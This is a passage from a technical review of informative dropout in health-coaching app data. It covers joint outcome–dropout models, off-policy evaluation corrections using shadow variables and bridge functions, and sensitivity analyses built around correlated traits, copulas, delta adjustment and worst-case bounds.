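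Some averages would still be wrong despite that zero correlation. The active-user average after eight weeks is correct, but an average over all active user-weeks up to then is 0.58, because responders stayed longer in the first half. By week 12, the active-user average is too low. A single hazard ratio for the whole period, like the one from Brighten, would also hide the change because it combines two opposite effects.

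None of these studies estimates the link separately for early and late departures, though Saxon and colleagues come closest. Among patients whose therapy ended before session 8, about 54% had completed it, compared with about 90% of those who stopped at session 8 or later. This fits a pattern in which early leavers tend to be disappointed and later leavers satisfied. But because the service generally offered 8 to 12 sessions, many later endings may reflect the number of sessions offered rather than the patient's progress. The small study of veterans with diabetes, where the negative link seemed to fade by week 12, also fits part of the pattern.

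Other evidence doesn't fit this pattern. In Lawler and colleagues' interviews, people who left because they felt ready had received an average of 3.6 progress reviews, and people who left for negative reasons had received 3.4, so neither group clearly left earlier. The study included only people who had finished a module and received fewer than six reviews, which excluded the earliest and latest leavers. The heavy early users that Meyer and colleagues describe are a clearer exception. They stopped quickly but improved more than people who used the programme for longer.

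A proper test would need many more departures than most of these studies recorded. With equal numbers of improvers and non-improvers, a study needs about 90 departures to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.56, and about 510 to detect one of 0.78. To detect whether the association reverses over time, it would need that many departures in the early period and again in the late period.

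## Can the link be estimated from the data a coaching system records?

A log with enough departures could show whether users who improve leave sooner, but not whether users whom the coaching helps leave sooner. Two obstacles prevent the second estimate, and removing one would not remove the other. The log ends when a user leaves, so later outcomes are missing. Nobody can observe how much coaching helped a particular user, either, because no one goes through the same twelve weeks both with and without it.

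### Complete follow-up does not reveal benefit

Suppose a trial assigns 500 people to a walking coach and 500 to no coach, then measures everyone's steps at week 12, including people who deleted the app. In the coached group, 250 people have improved by at least 1,000 steps a day, compared with 150 in the control group. If the coach kept nobody from improving, about 100 people improved because of it, and the other 150 would have improved anyway. Of the 250 coached people who improved, 175 still use the app, compared with 75 of the 250 who didn't improve.

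Improvers are clearly less likely to leave, but people the coach helped could be either more or less likely to leave than the rest. If the 175 active improvers include all 100 people the coach helped, then 100% of the people it helped are still active, compared with 38% of the other 400. If they instead include only 25 of the people it helped, plus all 150 who would have improved anyway, the figures are 25% and 56%. The trial's records would be the same in both cases, but the response–dropout dependence is strongly negative in the first and positive in the second.

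### What randomisation adds

Randomisation can show which kinds of people benefit more, and a usage log can show which kinds stay. Let *X* be something the developer records at enrolment, such as age group, and let *S* be 1 for users who are still active at week 12 and 0 for the rest. The covariance that drives the bias then splits into two parts:

Cov(*B*, *S*) = Cov(E[*B* | *X*], E[*S* | *X*]) + E[Cov(*B*, *S* | *X*)].

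A trial with complete outcomes can estimate the first part, which compares subgroups, but not the second, which is the link between benefit and staying among people in the same subgroup.

The second part may be much larger. Suppose half the two-type cohort is under 40, and 70% of the younger users are responders, compared with 30% of the older ones. The average benefits in the trial would be 0.70 and 0.30, and the log would show that 42% of younger users and 26% of older users remain after twelve weeks. From these figures, an analyst would calculate a covariance of 0.016 and a bias of 0.05, whereas the true values are 0.0995 and 0.29.

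Subgroup comparisons can also give the wrong sign for the link. Suppose that 35% of younger responders and 15% of older responders remain, compared with 59% and 31% of non-responders of the same ages. The subgroup benefits and retention rates are the same as before, and the group that benefits more still stays longer. But the average benefit among active users is 0.42, below the true average of 0.50. Dividing users more finely helps only if the extra characteristics predict benefit, and it requires a larger trial. A trial needs four times as many people to estimate the difference in benefit between two equal subgroups as precisely as the overall benefit.

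A coach can also randomise within each person through a micro-randomised trial, in which the software decides at random each time whether to send a prompt. Every user then has both prompted and unprompted days, and comparing them gives a very noisy estimate of that person's response. If a user's steps vary by about 3,000 from day to day, comparing seven prompted days with seven unprompted ones gives a standard error of about 1,600 steps. But these errors tend to cancel across users, so the covariance between estimated response and whether users later stay can still be fairly accurate.

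In the version of the two-type cohort where responders gain 1,000 steps and leave at 5% a week, 900 users complete the first two weeks. Among them, the covariance between response and still being active at week 12 is about 100 steps. The analyst's estimate would have a standard error of about 27 steps, which is small enough to show that the covariance is positive. With 42 users, the number in Gao and colleagues' testbed, the standard error would be about 126 steps, too large for the estimate to be useful.

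This is probably the best evidence about the link that a coaching system can collect by itself, but it measures only the immediate response to prompts. If a coach teaches someone to plan walks, that person also walks more on unprompted days, and the comparison misses that gain. It also excludes the 100 users who dropped out after the first week.

### Three families of model for missing outcomes

Statisticians have three main ways to model outcomes and dropout together. Let *Y* be a user's full series of outcomes, including unrecorded ones, and let *D* be the week the user leaves.

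A selection model starts with the outcomes of everyone who enrolled, then describes how those outcomes affect leaving:

f(*Y*, *D*) = f(*Y*) × P(*D* | *Y*).

The best-known version comes from Diggle and Kenward's 1994 paper on informative dropout. In a simple form, the log odds of leaving just before week *t* are

*a* + *b* × *Y*(*t* − 1) + *c* × *Y*(*t*),

where *Y*(*t* − 1) is the last recorded outcome and *Y*(*t*) is the one that would have come next. If *c* is zero, dropout is MAR. Otherwise it is MNAR.

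A pattern-mixture model divides people by when they left and describes the outcomes of each group:

f(*Y*, *D*) = P(*D*) × f(*Y* | *D*).

*A Bayesian natural cubic B-spline varying coefficient method for non-ignorable dropout* lets the slope of a person's outcomes depend on how long they stayed. An analyst can estimate the slope for people who left at week 4 from their first four weeks, but has to assume what happened to them afterwards.

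A shared-parameter model attributes the link to something unobserved about each person, *u*, which affects both outcomes and leaving. Among people with the same *u*, the two are independent:

f(*Y*, *D*) = average over *u* of f(*Y* | *u*) × P(*D* | *u*).

The two-type cohort is a model of this kind, in which *u* indicates whether the user is a responder. Frailty can also serve as *u* if it is related to outcomes.

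The choice of model family is partly a matter of convenience. In the HIV Epidemiology Research Study, more than half of the 1,310 women did not complete the planned visits, and earlier analyses suggested that those who left were sicker than their records showed. Hogan and colleagues analysed the data with a pattern-mixture model. *A sensitivity analysis approach for informative dropout using shared parameter models* later applied a shared-parameter model to data from the 850 women who had HIV and a CD4 count at enrolment.

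### Why a good fit doesn't settle the question

Suppose 1,000 people use a walking app and 400 leave just before week 2. Of the 600 who stay, 360 meet their step goal that week and 240 miss it. The app's log contains nothing else. Each row below describes a cohort that would produce this log.

| Leavers who would have met the goal | Chance of leaving, if they would have met it | Chance of leaving, if they would have missed it | Whole cohort meeting the goal |
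|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 400 | 18% | 57% | 44% |
| 240 of 400 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 360 of 400 | 50% | 14% | 72% |

The first column describes each cohort as a pattern-mixture model would, and the next two as a selection model would. People who are doing badly leave in the top row, while people who are doing well leave in the bottom row. Adding more users would give more precise estimates of the 360, the 240 and the 400 as shares of the cohort, but wouldn't help show which row is correct.

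Software for a selection model may still report a precise estimate of *c*, because the model also assumes a shape for the outcomes. Suppose the recorded changes in step count include many large gains but few large losses. If the analyst assumes that changes in the whole cohort follow a symmetrical bell curve, the model will imply that the missing losses belong to people who left, and therefore that people doing badly leave. If the analyst assumes that changes are naturally lopsided, there are no missing losses to explain. Both models can fit the recorded data equally well. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof that specifying a formula for outcomes and another for leaving isn't enough, in general, to identify the model without extra information.

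The usual checks for choosing a model can't resolve this. *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout*, which presents a joint model for trials that introduce a treatment to one group after another, suggests comparing predicted with observed values or using information criteria, which reward good fit and penalise complexity. These checks can reject a model that describes the recorded data badly, but all three rows of the table predict the same recorded data.

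### A simulation with and without a dropout model

Including the link in the model can help if the analyst knows its correct form. Björnsson, Friberg and Simonsson tested this in *Performance of non-linear mixed effects models with and without taking informative dropout*, using simulated drug trials with a placebo group and three dose groups, each with 45 patients. Each patient's dropout hazard depended on their predicted efficacy score, using a rule adapted from a model of dental pain. In the main scenario, between 25% and 55% of patients dropped out. The researchers analysed the simulated data with and without a dropout model, and repeated this 1,000 times for each scenario.

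They mainly examined the EC50, the drug concentration that produces half the maximum effect. With the correct dropout model, bias in the main scenario was under 5% according to the abstract and under 3% according to Björnsson and colleagues' poster. Without that model, bias in the EC50 was larger but still under 10%. The estimated speed at which the placebo effect appeared was off by about 15–20% in most scenarios. Bias in the EC50 grew with more dropout, a larger placebo effect or fewer measurements per patient, but adding patients didn't reduce it.

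These errors are modest, perhaps because each patient in the main scenario had nine measurements, which provide a lot of information about the efficacy score that drives dropout. The results with a dropout model are also a best case, because Björnsson and colleagues fitted the same model that had generated the data. An analyst with real data wouldn't know whether the dropout model was correct.

Omitting dropout had a more serious effect when the researchers used the fitted model to simulate new patients and compared them with the original data. The simulated patients matched the data poorly even when the estimated drug effects were accurate. The original data at late visits come only from patients who stayed, so a simulation in which everybody stays won't resemble them. *When Missing Does Not Mean Lost* similarly finds that the choice of dropout model seems to matter little for estimating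 trends over time but changes the average trends that analysts predict by simulation. A developer could therefore model users' responses well and still build a misleading simulated cohort by leaving out dropout.

### Correcting off-policy evaluation for dropout

Wang and colleagues study off-policy evaluation when a user leaves for good after the coach acts, so the log lacks that step's reward, the next state and everything later. They prove that standard estimators, which use only the recorded steps, converge on the correct value when data are missing at random but can be biased when they are not.

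The result under MAR holds because these methods estimate what follows each combination of state and action, then chain those estimates together. A plain average of rewards over active users can still be biased. Suppose a prompt adds 200 steps when users are tired and 600 when they are rested, and tired users are more likely to leave. The log will contain fewer and fewer tired users, so the plain average will rise. An estimator that tracks both states can still recover both effects and how often users move between the states. This works only if tired users who are about to leave respond like tired users who stay, and the log records who is tired.

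Under MNAR, Wang and colleagues correct the bias by giving each recorded step a weight of 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the probability of leaving given the state, action, reward and next state. If a good outcome has an 80% chance of being recorded and a bad one 40%, each recorded good outcome counts as 1.25 and each recorded bad one as 2.5. λ is hard to estimate because the rewards of people who left are missing.

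Their solution is an auxiliary variable, called a shadow variable, that the log always records. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Once the state, action, reward and next state are known, it has no further relationship with leaving.
- Among people whose outcomes are recorded, it helps to predict the reward or next state, even when the state and action are known.

An example shows why this helps. Suppose 200 users took a fitness test at enrolment, and 100 were fit and 100 unfit. After some left, the log contains these outcomes:

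| | Recorded good outcomes | Recorded bad outcomes | Left before measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| Unfit | 32 | 24 | 44 |

Let *g* and *b* be the chances that a good or bad outcome reaches the log. If fitness affects leaving only through the outcome, the weighted counts in each row must add up to 100:

64/*g* + 8/*b* = 100

32/*g* + 24/*b* = 100.

The solution is *g* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4. The corrected share of good outcomes is therefore 60%, compared with 75% among recorded outcomes. Wang and colleagues solve a more general version of these equations.

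But the first condition can't be confirmed from the log, because the same six counts would appear if 28% of fit users and 44% of unfit users left regardless of their outcomes. Dropout would then be MAR given fitness, and the true share of good outcomes would be 73%. The choice between 60% and 73% depends on whether fit people have a reason besides their outcomes to keep the app, such as enjoying the charts. Wang and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis when the shadow variable is in doubt.

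The method was tested on simulated users who were more likely to leave after higher rewards. The table shows results from 250 runs of ten steps each, using the version of the method with the correct formula for leaving.

| Users | Dropout | Estimator | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | MAR | Unweighted | −0.03 | 97% |
| 500 | MNAR | Unweighted | −0.60 | 90% |
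| 500 | MNAR | Weighted | −0.02 | 98% |
| 1,000 | MAR | Unweighted | −0.03 | 94% |
| 1,000 | MNAR | Unweighted | −0.61 | 82% |
| 1,000 | MNAR | Weighted | −0.02 | 94% |

Under MNAR, doubling the number of users did not change the unweighted error, but it narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so fewer of them contained the true value.

Wang and colleagues also used hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They took 4,490 complete records and deleted the later part of some under an MNAR rule. The value of the treatment policy that doctors had followed was 1.08 in the complete data, while the estimates after deletion were 0.50 without weighting and 0.99 with it. For three policies trained by reinforcement learning, the unweighted estimates were too low by about 0.7, and the weighted ones were within 0.1 of the complete-data values. All three sets of estimates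 ranked the four policies in the same order, so in this case the bias would not have changed the choice of policy.

In the original records, about 72% of patients lacked a complete 48-hour history, mostly because of early discharge. The shadow variable was the previous score on a scale of consciousness, on the argument that doctors discharge patients according to their current condition. Weighting raised the estimates by only 0.02 to 0.11, well below their standard errors of 0.33 to 0.61. Early discharge may have caused little bias, or the previous score may have been a poor shadow variable, and the records aren't enough to tell which.

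Even a perfect correction shows only what a policy would achieve if nobody's record ended early, not which individuals benefit. A developer could compare the values of coaching and no coaching in each recorded state, then check how often users leave from that state. But this has the same limit as comparing subgroups, because it misses any link between benefit and leaving among users in the same state.

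### Using the next state to replace a missing reward

Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study an easier problem, in which some rewards are missing but the log always contains the next state. For example, a patient may skip a questionnaire while the hospital still records laboratory results. The next state serves as the shadow variable, so the analyst doesn't have to find another one.

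Their method replaces a missing reward with the value of a bridge function, *b*, which depends on the state, the action and the next state. It must satisfy

E[*b*(state, action, next state) | reward, state, action] = reward.

So among all the occasions with the same state, action and true reward, the values of *b* must average out to that reward.

Suppose a user's reward is 1 on a good day and 0 on a bad day, and that the app records their energy the next morning. Energy is high after 80% of good days and 30% of bad days. The bridge function needs one value for high energy, *H*, and one for low energy, *L*, such that

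0.8*H* + 0.2*L* = 1

0.3*H* + 0.7*L* = 0.

The solution is *H* = 1.4 and *L* = −0.6. Neither is a possible reward, but they average to the right one.

Suppose that half of 1,000 days are good, and that users report 80% of good days and 40% of bad ones. The average reported reward is 0.67. Of the 400 unreported days, 170 are followed by high energy and 230 by low energy. The bridge function assigns these days a total reward of 170 × 1.4 − 230 × 0.6 = 100, which gives the correct average over all days, (400 + 100)/1,000 = 0.50. Ordinary prediction from the reported days would give 0.63, because at each energy level good days are more common among reported days than among unreported ones.

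An analyst can estimate *H* and *L* from the reported days if, given the current state and action, reporting depends on the next state only through the reward. But filling in an unreported day requires the next morning's energy. If a user deletes the app and its sensors stop, there is no next state to put into the function, so Wei and colleagues' method suits skipped surveys but not users who drop out.

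The condition may fail even for skipped surveys. In Liu and colleagues' model of the ADAPT trial, perceived usefulness affects both whether people complete the weekly survey and how much they walk later. Unless the recorded state captures perceived usefulness, survey completion and later walking are related even after accounting for the missing reward.

Wei and colleagues simulated runs of eight steps with 64 to 2,048 users and about 20%, 40% or 80% of rewards missing. The bridge method had the lowest average squared error in every case. With 512 users, its error stayed below about 1 for runs of up to 16 steps. Filling in missing rewards by ordinary regression produced much larger errors in longer runs, with a squared error above 100 million at 32 steps even when only 20% of rewards were missing. The bridge method's advantage was smaller when rewards depended linearly on the states.

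They also tested the method on sepsis records from 13,943 patients. The records contained every reward, so the researchers could delete some, mostly low ones, and compare each estimate with the value from the full data.

| Method | Error with 20% of rewards missing | Error with 80% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge function | 0.05 | 2.66 |
| Weighting | 1.20 | 9.59 |
| Using only recorded rewards | 1.59 | 9.44 |
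| Filling in by ordinary regression | 3.27 | 17.70 |

The full-data values were 2.94 and 2.32, which differ because the policy being evaluated gives lower doses after a missing reward. At 80% missingness, Wei and colleagues' method estimated 4.98, more than twice the correct 2.32, although they describe it as close to the full-data result even with severe missingness. The weighting method adapts an estimator that Wang and colleagues designed for permanent dropout, so its poor results here don't show how well the original estimator handles that problem.

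### Data that would make the problem easier

Frequent measurement before people leave can bring dropout closer to missing at random (MAR). If someone's mood falls on Tuesday and they delete the app on Thursday, a daily questionnaire can record the fall, but a weekly one sent on Sundays would miss it. *Which individuals make dropout informative?* notes that an ordinary mixed model is adequate when dropout depends only on measured values. Björnsson and colleagues simulated an eightfold range of measurement intervals and found that longer intervals increased the bias. But extra questionnaires can also cause people to drop out, so automatic measurements are preferable where they are good enough.

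With the user's permission, a phone or wristband could keep counting steps passively after the user loses interest in the coach and the prompts stop. This would supply the later outcomes and the next state that Wei and colleagues' method needs. Hospital records similarly supply outcomes for patients who skip questionnaires. But the sensor data may stop too. In the data behind Gao and colleagues' testbed, dropping out meant no longer wearing the Fitbit for long enough each day, so the Fitbit could not supply the missing outcomes.

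Following up people who leave is the most direct way to learn their outcomes. The MoodGYM researchers, for example, got answers at six weeks from many people who had not completed the program. A developer with less money can follow up a random sample. If a developer emails all 659 users who have left, and 52 of the 130 who reply still walk more than when they enrolled, the share of all 659 who do could be anywhere from 8% to 88%, because the outcomes of the other 529 are unknown. If the developer instead picks 100 leavers at random, reaches 90 by repeated phone calls and finds that 36 still walk more, the share in the sample is between 36% and 46%. Sampling error widens that range by about 10 points in each direction. The smaller survey is much more informative because nearly everyone selected for it was reached.

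These calls measure improvement, so to estimate benefit the developer also needs a randomised control group, followed up just as carefully.

Randomised incentives to stay can provide evidence about the link itself. Wei and colleagues contrast shadow variables with instrumental variables, which affect whether data are missing but have no direct effect on the outcome. A randomly offered payment for keeping a step counter on and the coach's prompts switched on could be an instrumental variable, as long as the payment doesn't depend on how far people walk. The Brighten trials paid their participants, and a trial that varied the payment at random could compare the people who stayed at each amount.

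Suppose a developer offers payment to 1,000 users of the two-type cohort and not to another 1,000, and randomises prompts in both groups to measure the average benefit among active users. After twelve weeks, 341 unpaid users remain, with an average benefit of 0.79 and a total of 270, and 500 paid users remain, with an average of 0.70 and a total of 350. If payment didn't make anybody leave, it kept an extra 159 people, whose average benefit is (350 − 270)/159 = 0.50. They benefit less than the people who would have stayed anyway, which is evidence of a negative dependence. The average benefit for the 500 who left despite the payment is unknown. If individual benefits can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average for all 1,000 could be between 0.35 and 0.85.

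## How should a sensitivity analysis over the link be built and read?

A developer who can't estimate the link between benefit and dropout can still run the simulation under many possible links and see whether the conclusion holds. Trials of real apps rarely run a similar check. Goldberg, Bolt and Davidson (2021), in *Data Missing Not at Random in Mobile Health Research*, reviewed 36 trials of mental health apps and found that none had tested how its results would change if the data lost to dropout were missing not at random (MNAR). *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* recommends a main analysis under the most plausible assumption about missing data, followed by others under plausible alternatives.

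### A procedure

The procedure below gives each simulated user two lasting traits, their response to coaching and their frailty, and varies the correlation ρ between them. A positive ρ means that people who respond more leave sooner.

```
INPUT  d[1..T]  share of active users who left each week
                under the current coach
       s        spread of the log hazard between users

for each ρ in the chosen range:

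    for each user i:
        draw standard normals x[i], z[i] with correlation ρ
        response[i] = mean response + spread × x[i]
        frailty[i]  = exp(s × z[i])
        draw and store every other random number user i needs

    # re-fit, with the current coach running
    for each week t:
        find base[t] so that the average over active users of
            1 − exp(−base[t] × frailty[i] × irritation[i,t])
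        equals d[t]; then remove the users who leave

    # evaluate
    for each policy:
        run the same users with base[1..T] and the stored numbers
        run them again without a coach to get each one's benefit
        record the share active and the active-user average
        record the enrolled-user average for several
            shares of the gain kept after leaving
        record the hazard ratio per standard deviation of benefit
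```

The exponential formula keeps every weekly hazard between 0 and 1. Irritation is the effect of the coach's messages on leaving, and equals 1 if the messages have no effect. The re-fit uses the current coach because the retention data come from its users. Other policies then run with the same base rates, so more people leave under a policy that annoys them.

Reusing stored random numbers ensures that differences between policies and between values of ρ come from the design rather than chance. The simulations in *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for repeated count outcomes using negative binomial margins* (2026) used the same method, generating each participant's dropout and complete outcomes from the same draws.

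### Why retention has to stay the same

Suppose both types in the two-type cohort leave at 10% a week, and the developer wants responders to leave at 0.56 times the rate of the others. There are several ways to do this, with different results after twelve weeks:

| Change | Users remaining | Active-user average | Enrolled-user average, leavers keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link, both at 10% | 28% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
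| Lower responders to 5.6% | 39% | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Raise the others to 17.9% | 19% | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Re-fit, with responders at 7.6% and the others at 13.5% | 28% | 0.69 | 0.19 |

The hazard ratio is 0.56 in the last three rows, but only the re-fitted version isolates the ratio's effect. In the second row, about half of the rise in the enrolled-user average comes from lower overall dropout. In the third, extra dropout among non-responders makes the active-user average look like a worse guide than the link alone would.

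The last row matches retention only at week 12, whereas the procedure matches it every week. Weekly matching is needed because a link also changes the shape of the retention curve by removing high-hazard users early.

With correlated traits and no irritation, the re-fit makes no difference, because changing ρ changes which users are frail but not how many. The re-fit is necessary if the coach prompts strong responders more often, or if the developer puts benefit directly into the hazard formula. It takes little work, so it is worth running every time as a check.

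A developer may have fitted more than retention to data. *A sensitivity analysis approach for informative dropout using shared parameter models* states the general rule that a sensitivity parameter should not affect how well the model fits the observed data. If the average benefit came from a trial that followed up everyone, it should stay the same at every ρ. If it came only from users who stayed, the average among those users should stay the same, and the whole cohort's average should change. Suppose 79% of the users remaining at week 12 respond to coaching. Responders then make up 79% of the original cohort if both types leave at the same rate, but 50% under the original hazards of 5% and 15%.

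### Reporting the hazard ratio with ρ

In the procedure, a user whose response is one standard deviation higher has exp(*s*ρ) times the hazard, other things being equal. With ρ = −0.3, this ratio is 0.74 if *s* = 1 and 0.91 if *s* = 0.3. A reader given only ρ = −0.3 therefore cannot work out how much the hazard varies with response.

The ratio is more useful because it determines how fast the bias starts to grow. If benefit is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_B, and the average hazard is *h*, then the active-user average initially rises each week by about

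−ln(hazard ratio) × σ_B × *h*.

With a ratio of 0.74, a spread of 500 steps and a hazard of 10%, this is 15 steps a week. A cohort with ρ = −1 and *s* = 0.3 would also give 15 steps, because *s*ρ is the same. The two cohorts diverge later, so the report should also include ρ and *s*.

Results from published models often need to be converted into a ratio. The HIV analysis in *A sensitivity analysis approach* used a probit model, in which a normal curve turns a score into a dropout probability. A woman whose CD4 count fell one standard deviation more slowly than average had a score 0.31 lower. That would reduce a 10% chance of dropping out at a visit to 5.6%, a ratio of 0.56.

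### Other ways to build the link

Correlated traits are the simplest choice, and statisticians use similar models for real data. *Predictors of decline in self-reported health* uses the correlation between the unexplained parts of an outcome model and a dropout model as its sensitivity parameter, where zero means that dropout can be ignored. *A bi-dimensional finite mixture model for longitudinal data subject to dropout* (2017) gives each person separate random effects for outcomes and dropout, and varies the link between them in data from the Leiden 85+ Study. Estimates assuming MAR were too low when the correlation between those effects was strongly positive, and tended to be too high when it was strongly negative. But for the effect of age, 85% of the estimates stayed inside the original confidence interval.

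A Gaussian copula joins benefit directly to the week a user leaves. The developer draws two standard normal numbers with correlation *r* and converts each to a percentile. One percentile determines the benefit, using any distribution the developer chooses, and the other determines the leaving week, using the observed retention curve. Retention therefore matches the data at every *r* without a re-fit. A positive *r* means people who benefit more leave later, so its sign is the opposite of ρ's.

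If benefit is normally distributed, the bias has a simple formula. With 34.1% of users remaining, it is

1.08 × *r* × σ_B,

where 1.08 is the average of a standard normal variable among its highest 34.1% of values. For *r* = 0.3 and a spread of 500 steps, the active-user average is about 160 steps too high.

For skewed benefits, a rank correlation is easier to interpret. *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* (2018) gives the conversion, (6/π) × arcsin(*r*/2), which turns an *r* of 0.5 into 0.48. The paper used copulas to link each cancer patient's potential survival times under two treatments. Replacing the Gaussian copula with another type moved the lower limit of the estimated effect from −0.098 to −0.099 and left the upper limit at −0.008. This is some evidence that the type of copula need not matter much, although both of the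 linked variables were survival times.

The copula fixes each user's dropout week before the coach does anything, so it can be used to compare two wordings of the same message, but not a coach that sends one prompt a week with one that sends ten.

A hazard that depends on recent progress does let the coach affect dropout. Medical researchers use joint models with this structure. In *Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal patient-reported outcomes and survival* (2026), an association parameter links lung patients' risk of death to the course of their reported health. A walking simulator could similarly lower a user's log hazard by 0.5 for each 1,000-step gain in their daily count.

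Dropout depends on users' total improvement, only some of which is benefit from treatment. Suppose benefit has a standard deviation of 500 steps, and changes from other causes are independent of it with a standard deviation of 1,000. The hazard ratio for dropout is then 0.57 per standard deviation of improvement, but a weaker 0.78 per standard deviation of benefit. If people who would have improved anyway benefit less, the link between benefit and dropout is weaker still. It disappears when the correlation between benefit and the other changes is −0.5, and reverses when the correlation is more negative.

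| Way of building the link | What the developer sets | Does retention need a re-fit? | Can the coach affect who leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits | ρ and *s* | Only if the coach's actions or benefit itself affect the hazard | Yes |
| Gaussian copula | *r* between benefit and leaving week | No | No |
| Hazard responds to progress | Effect of recent progress on the hazard | Yes | Yes |

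In the progress version, if the app records everything that counts as progress, dropout is MAR and an analyst can correct for it from the logs. Dropout is usually MNAR when the link comes from correlated traits.

### A link whose sign changes

Users may leave early because they are disappointed and later because they are satisfied. Giving users two kinds of exit is a more natural way to model this than reversing the sign of ρ at week 5. *Joint modeling of multivariate longitudinal data and the dropout process* does this for intensive care, where patients leave by dying or by being discharged alive. The link between an organ failure score and leaving was about +3 for death and −3 for discharge.

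For a coach, let *g* be the weekly hazard of giving up for a user with average benefit, and *f* the hazard of finishing because they have reached their goal. If *b* is a user's benefit in standard deviations from the mean, then

hazard = *g* × exp(−0.4*b*) + *f* × exp(0.4*b*).

Suppose *g* is 10% and *f* is 2% in the first weeks. Someone one standard deviation above the mean then has a weekly hazard of leaving of 9.7%, compared with 16.3% for someone one standard deviation below. Later, *g* falls to 2% and *f* rises to 6%, and the hazards become 10.3% and 7.0%. The link changes sign even though the 0.4 stays constant, because the sign depends on whether *g* or *f* is larger.

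This version also allows a different rule for what happens after each kind of exit, such as letting people who finish keep their whole gain while people who give up lose it. A retention curve shows only the total of the two hazards, so the developer would need an exit question or interviews to decide how to divide it.

### Delta adjustment and tipping points

Another approach, delta adjustment, makes assumptions only about leavers' outcomes and does not model why people drop out. It is a form of pattern-mixture model. *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (2025) defines δ as the difference in average outcome between people with and without data, after allowing for other recorded variables. The analyst fills in the missing outcomes several times as if they were missing at random (MAR), adds δ to each filled-in value, analyses each completed dataset,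 and combines the results.

*Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) points out that δ can't be estimated from the data. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst increases δ until the conclusion changes.

Policies A and B from the earlier comparison provide a simple case. After twelve weeks, 30% of B's users remain, with an average benefit of 0.80, while A's average is 0.50. Suppose the target is the average benefit if everyone had kept the coach. With no other recorded variables, B's average is

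0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × (0.80 + δ) = 0.80 + 0.70δ.

This falls to 0.50 when δ is −0.43. B is therefore better than A only if its leavers would average more than 0.37. Their true average is 0.30, so δ is −0.50 and A is better.

That calculation assumes that A's leavers are like its stayers, which is true because A helps everyone equally. If the developer had applied the same δ to both policies, the adjustment would have lowered A's average slightly more than B's, because A has slightly more leavers, and B would have looked better at every negative value. *A monotone data augmentation algorithm for longitudinal data analysis* (2019) describes the alternative, which is to vary δ separately in the two groups and find the region where the conclusion fails. Here, B is ahead when

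δ_B > 1.03 × δ_A − 0.43.

For instance, if A's leavers would average 0.20 less than its stayers, B's leavers could average up to 0.64 less than B's stayers before B lost its lead.

Goldberg and colleagues' worked example has the same difficulty. They reanalysed a trial in which 343 people received a meditation app or joined a waiting list, and final distress scores were missing for 60% of the app group and 42% of the waiting list. They filled in the missing scores, then made all of them worse by the same amount:

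| Amount added, in residual standard deviations | Effect of the app on distress | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1.10 | −0.20 | 0.08 |

The effect stays significant up to a penalty of at least 0.80 standard deviations, but this can overstate its robustness. When both groups receive the penalty, the estimate moves only because more scores were missing in the app group. At this rate it would reach zero at about 2.8 standard deviations. Adding the penalty to the app group alone would bring it to zero at about 0.9, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The second version is closer to Goldberg and colleagues' concern that the people leaving were those who got nothing from the app.

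The result also depends on when δ is applied. According to *An efficient multiple imputation algorithm for control-based and delta-adjusted pattern mixture models* (2016), an analyst can apply it once, at the first missed visit, or at every visit after dropout. Suppose δ is −300 steps and each week's step count carries over half of any change from the week before. By the fourth week after dropout, the single adjustment shrinks to −38 steps, while the repeated adjustments add up to −563. *A Bayesian Approach for Nonignorable Dropout in Bivariate Longitudinal Models* (2026) describes a smoother version, in which the shift starts at zero when a person drops out and each later value depends partly on the one before.

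*Remiod* (2022) calls a result robust if its tipping point is large and clinically implausible. But the size of the tipping point also depends on how many people left, when they left, and how the analyst filled in their outcomes. For this reason, *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) advises against interpreting the size in isolation, and recommends first comparing the baseline characteristics of leavers and stayers in each group. If B's leavers were much less active than its stayers at the start, a δ of −0.43 would be easier to believe.

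### Sensitivity analysis with shared random effects

The correlated-traits simulator is a form of shared-parameter model. *Semiparametric regression models and sensitivity analysis of longitudinal data with nonrandom dropouts* (Todem, Kim and colleagues, 2010) proposes a version whose dropout selection parameter has a direct interpretation. Its sensitivity analysis includes both parametric models and semiparametric ones, which leave part of the mathematical form open, and produces a range of inferences instead of a single corrected estimate.

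In a fully parametric model, changing a parameter in the dropout equation can also change the fit to the recorded data, which makes it hard to tell an implausible link from a poor fit. *A sensitivity analysis approach for informative dropout using shared parameter models* avoids this by fitting the model once and then varying only what happens after people leave. In its reanalysis of the HIV Epidemiology Research Study, each woman's CD4 trend could bend downwards when she dropped out. The bend was *a* standard deviations of her estimated slope if she left after the first of 12 visits, and an eleventh of that if she missed only the last.

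The researchers gave *a* a triangular distribution from −2 to 0, with its peak at −1. Even before this adjustment, the shared-parameter model estimated a decline in the reference group about a third steeper than a model assuming MAR did. After the adjustment, the 95% interval for the difference between women with the highest viral loads and those in the next group no longer included zero. In both groups, the interval for the effect of antiretroviral treatment now included zero. The researchers concluded that the main results were not overly sensitive, since women with higher viral loads still had larger declines.

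The range allows women to do worse after leaving than the model predicted, but never better. That is reasonable for untreated HIV, but when the treatment is a coach, it would exclude people who leave because they can manage alone.

### Worst-case bounds

To calculate the widest possible range, an analyst needs to assume only limits on how much any one person could benefit. In the two-type cohort, 341 of 1,000 users remain after twelve weeks, and 270 of them, or 79%, are responders. The share of responders in the whole cohort would be 270/1,000 = 0.27 if none of the 659 leavers were responders, and 929/1,000 = 0.93 if all of them were. The true share of 0.50 must lie between these bounds.

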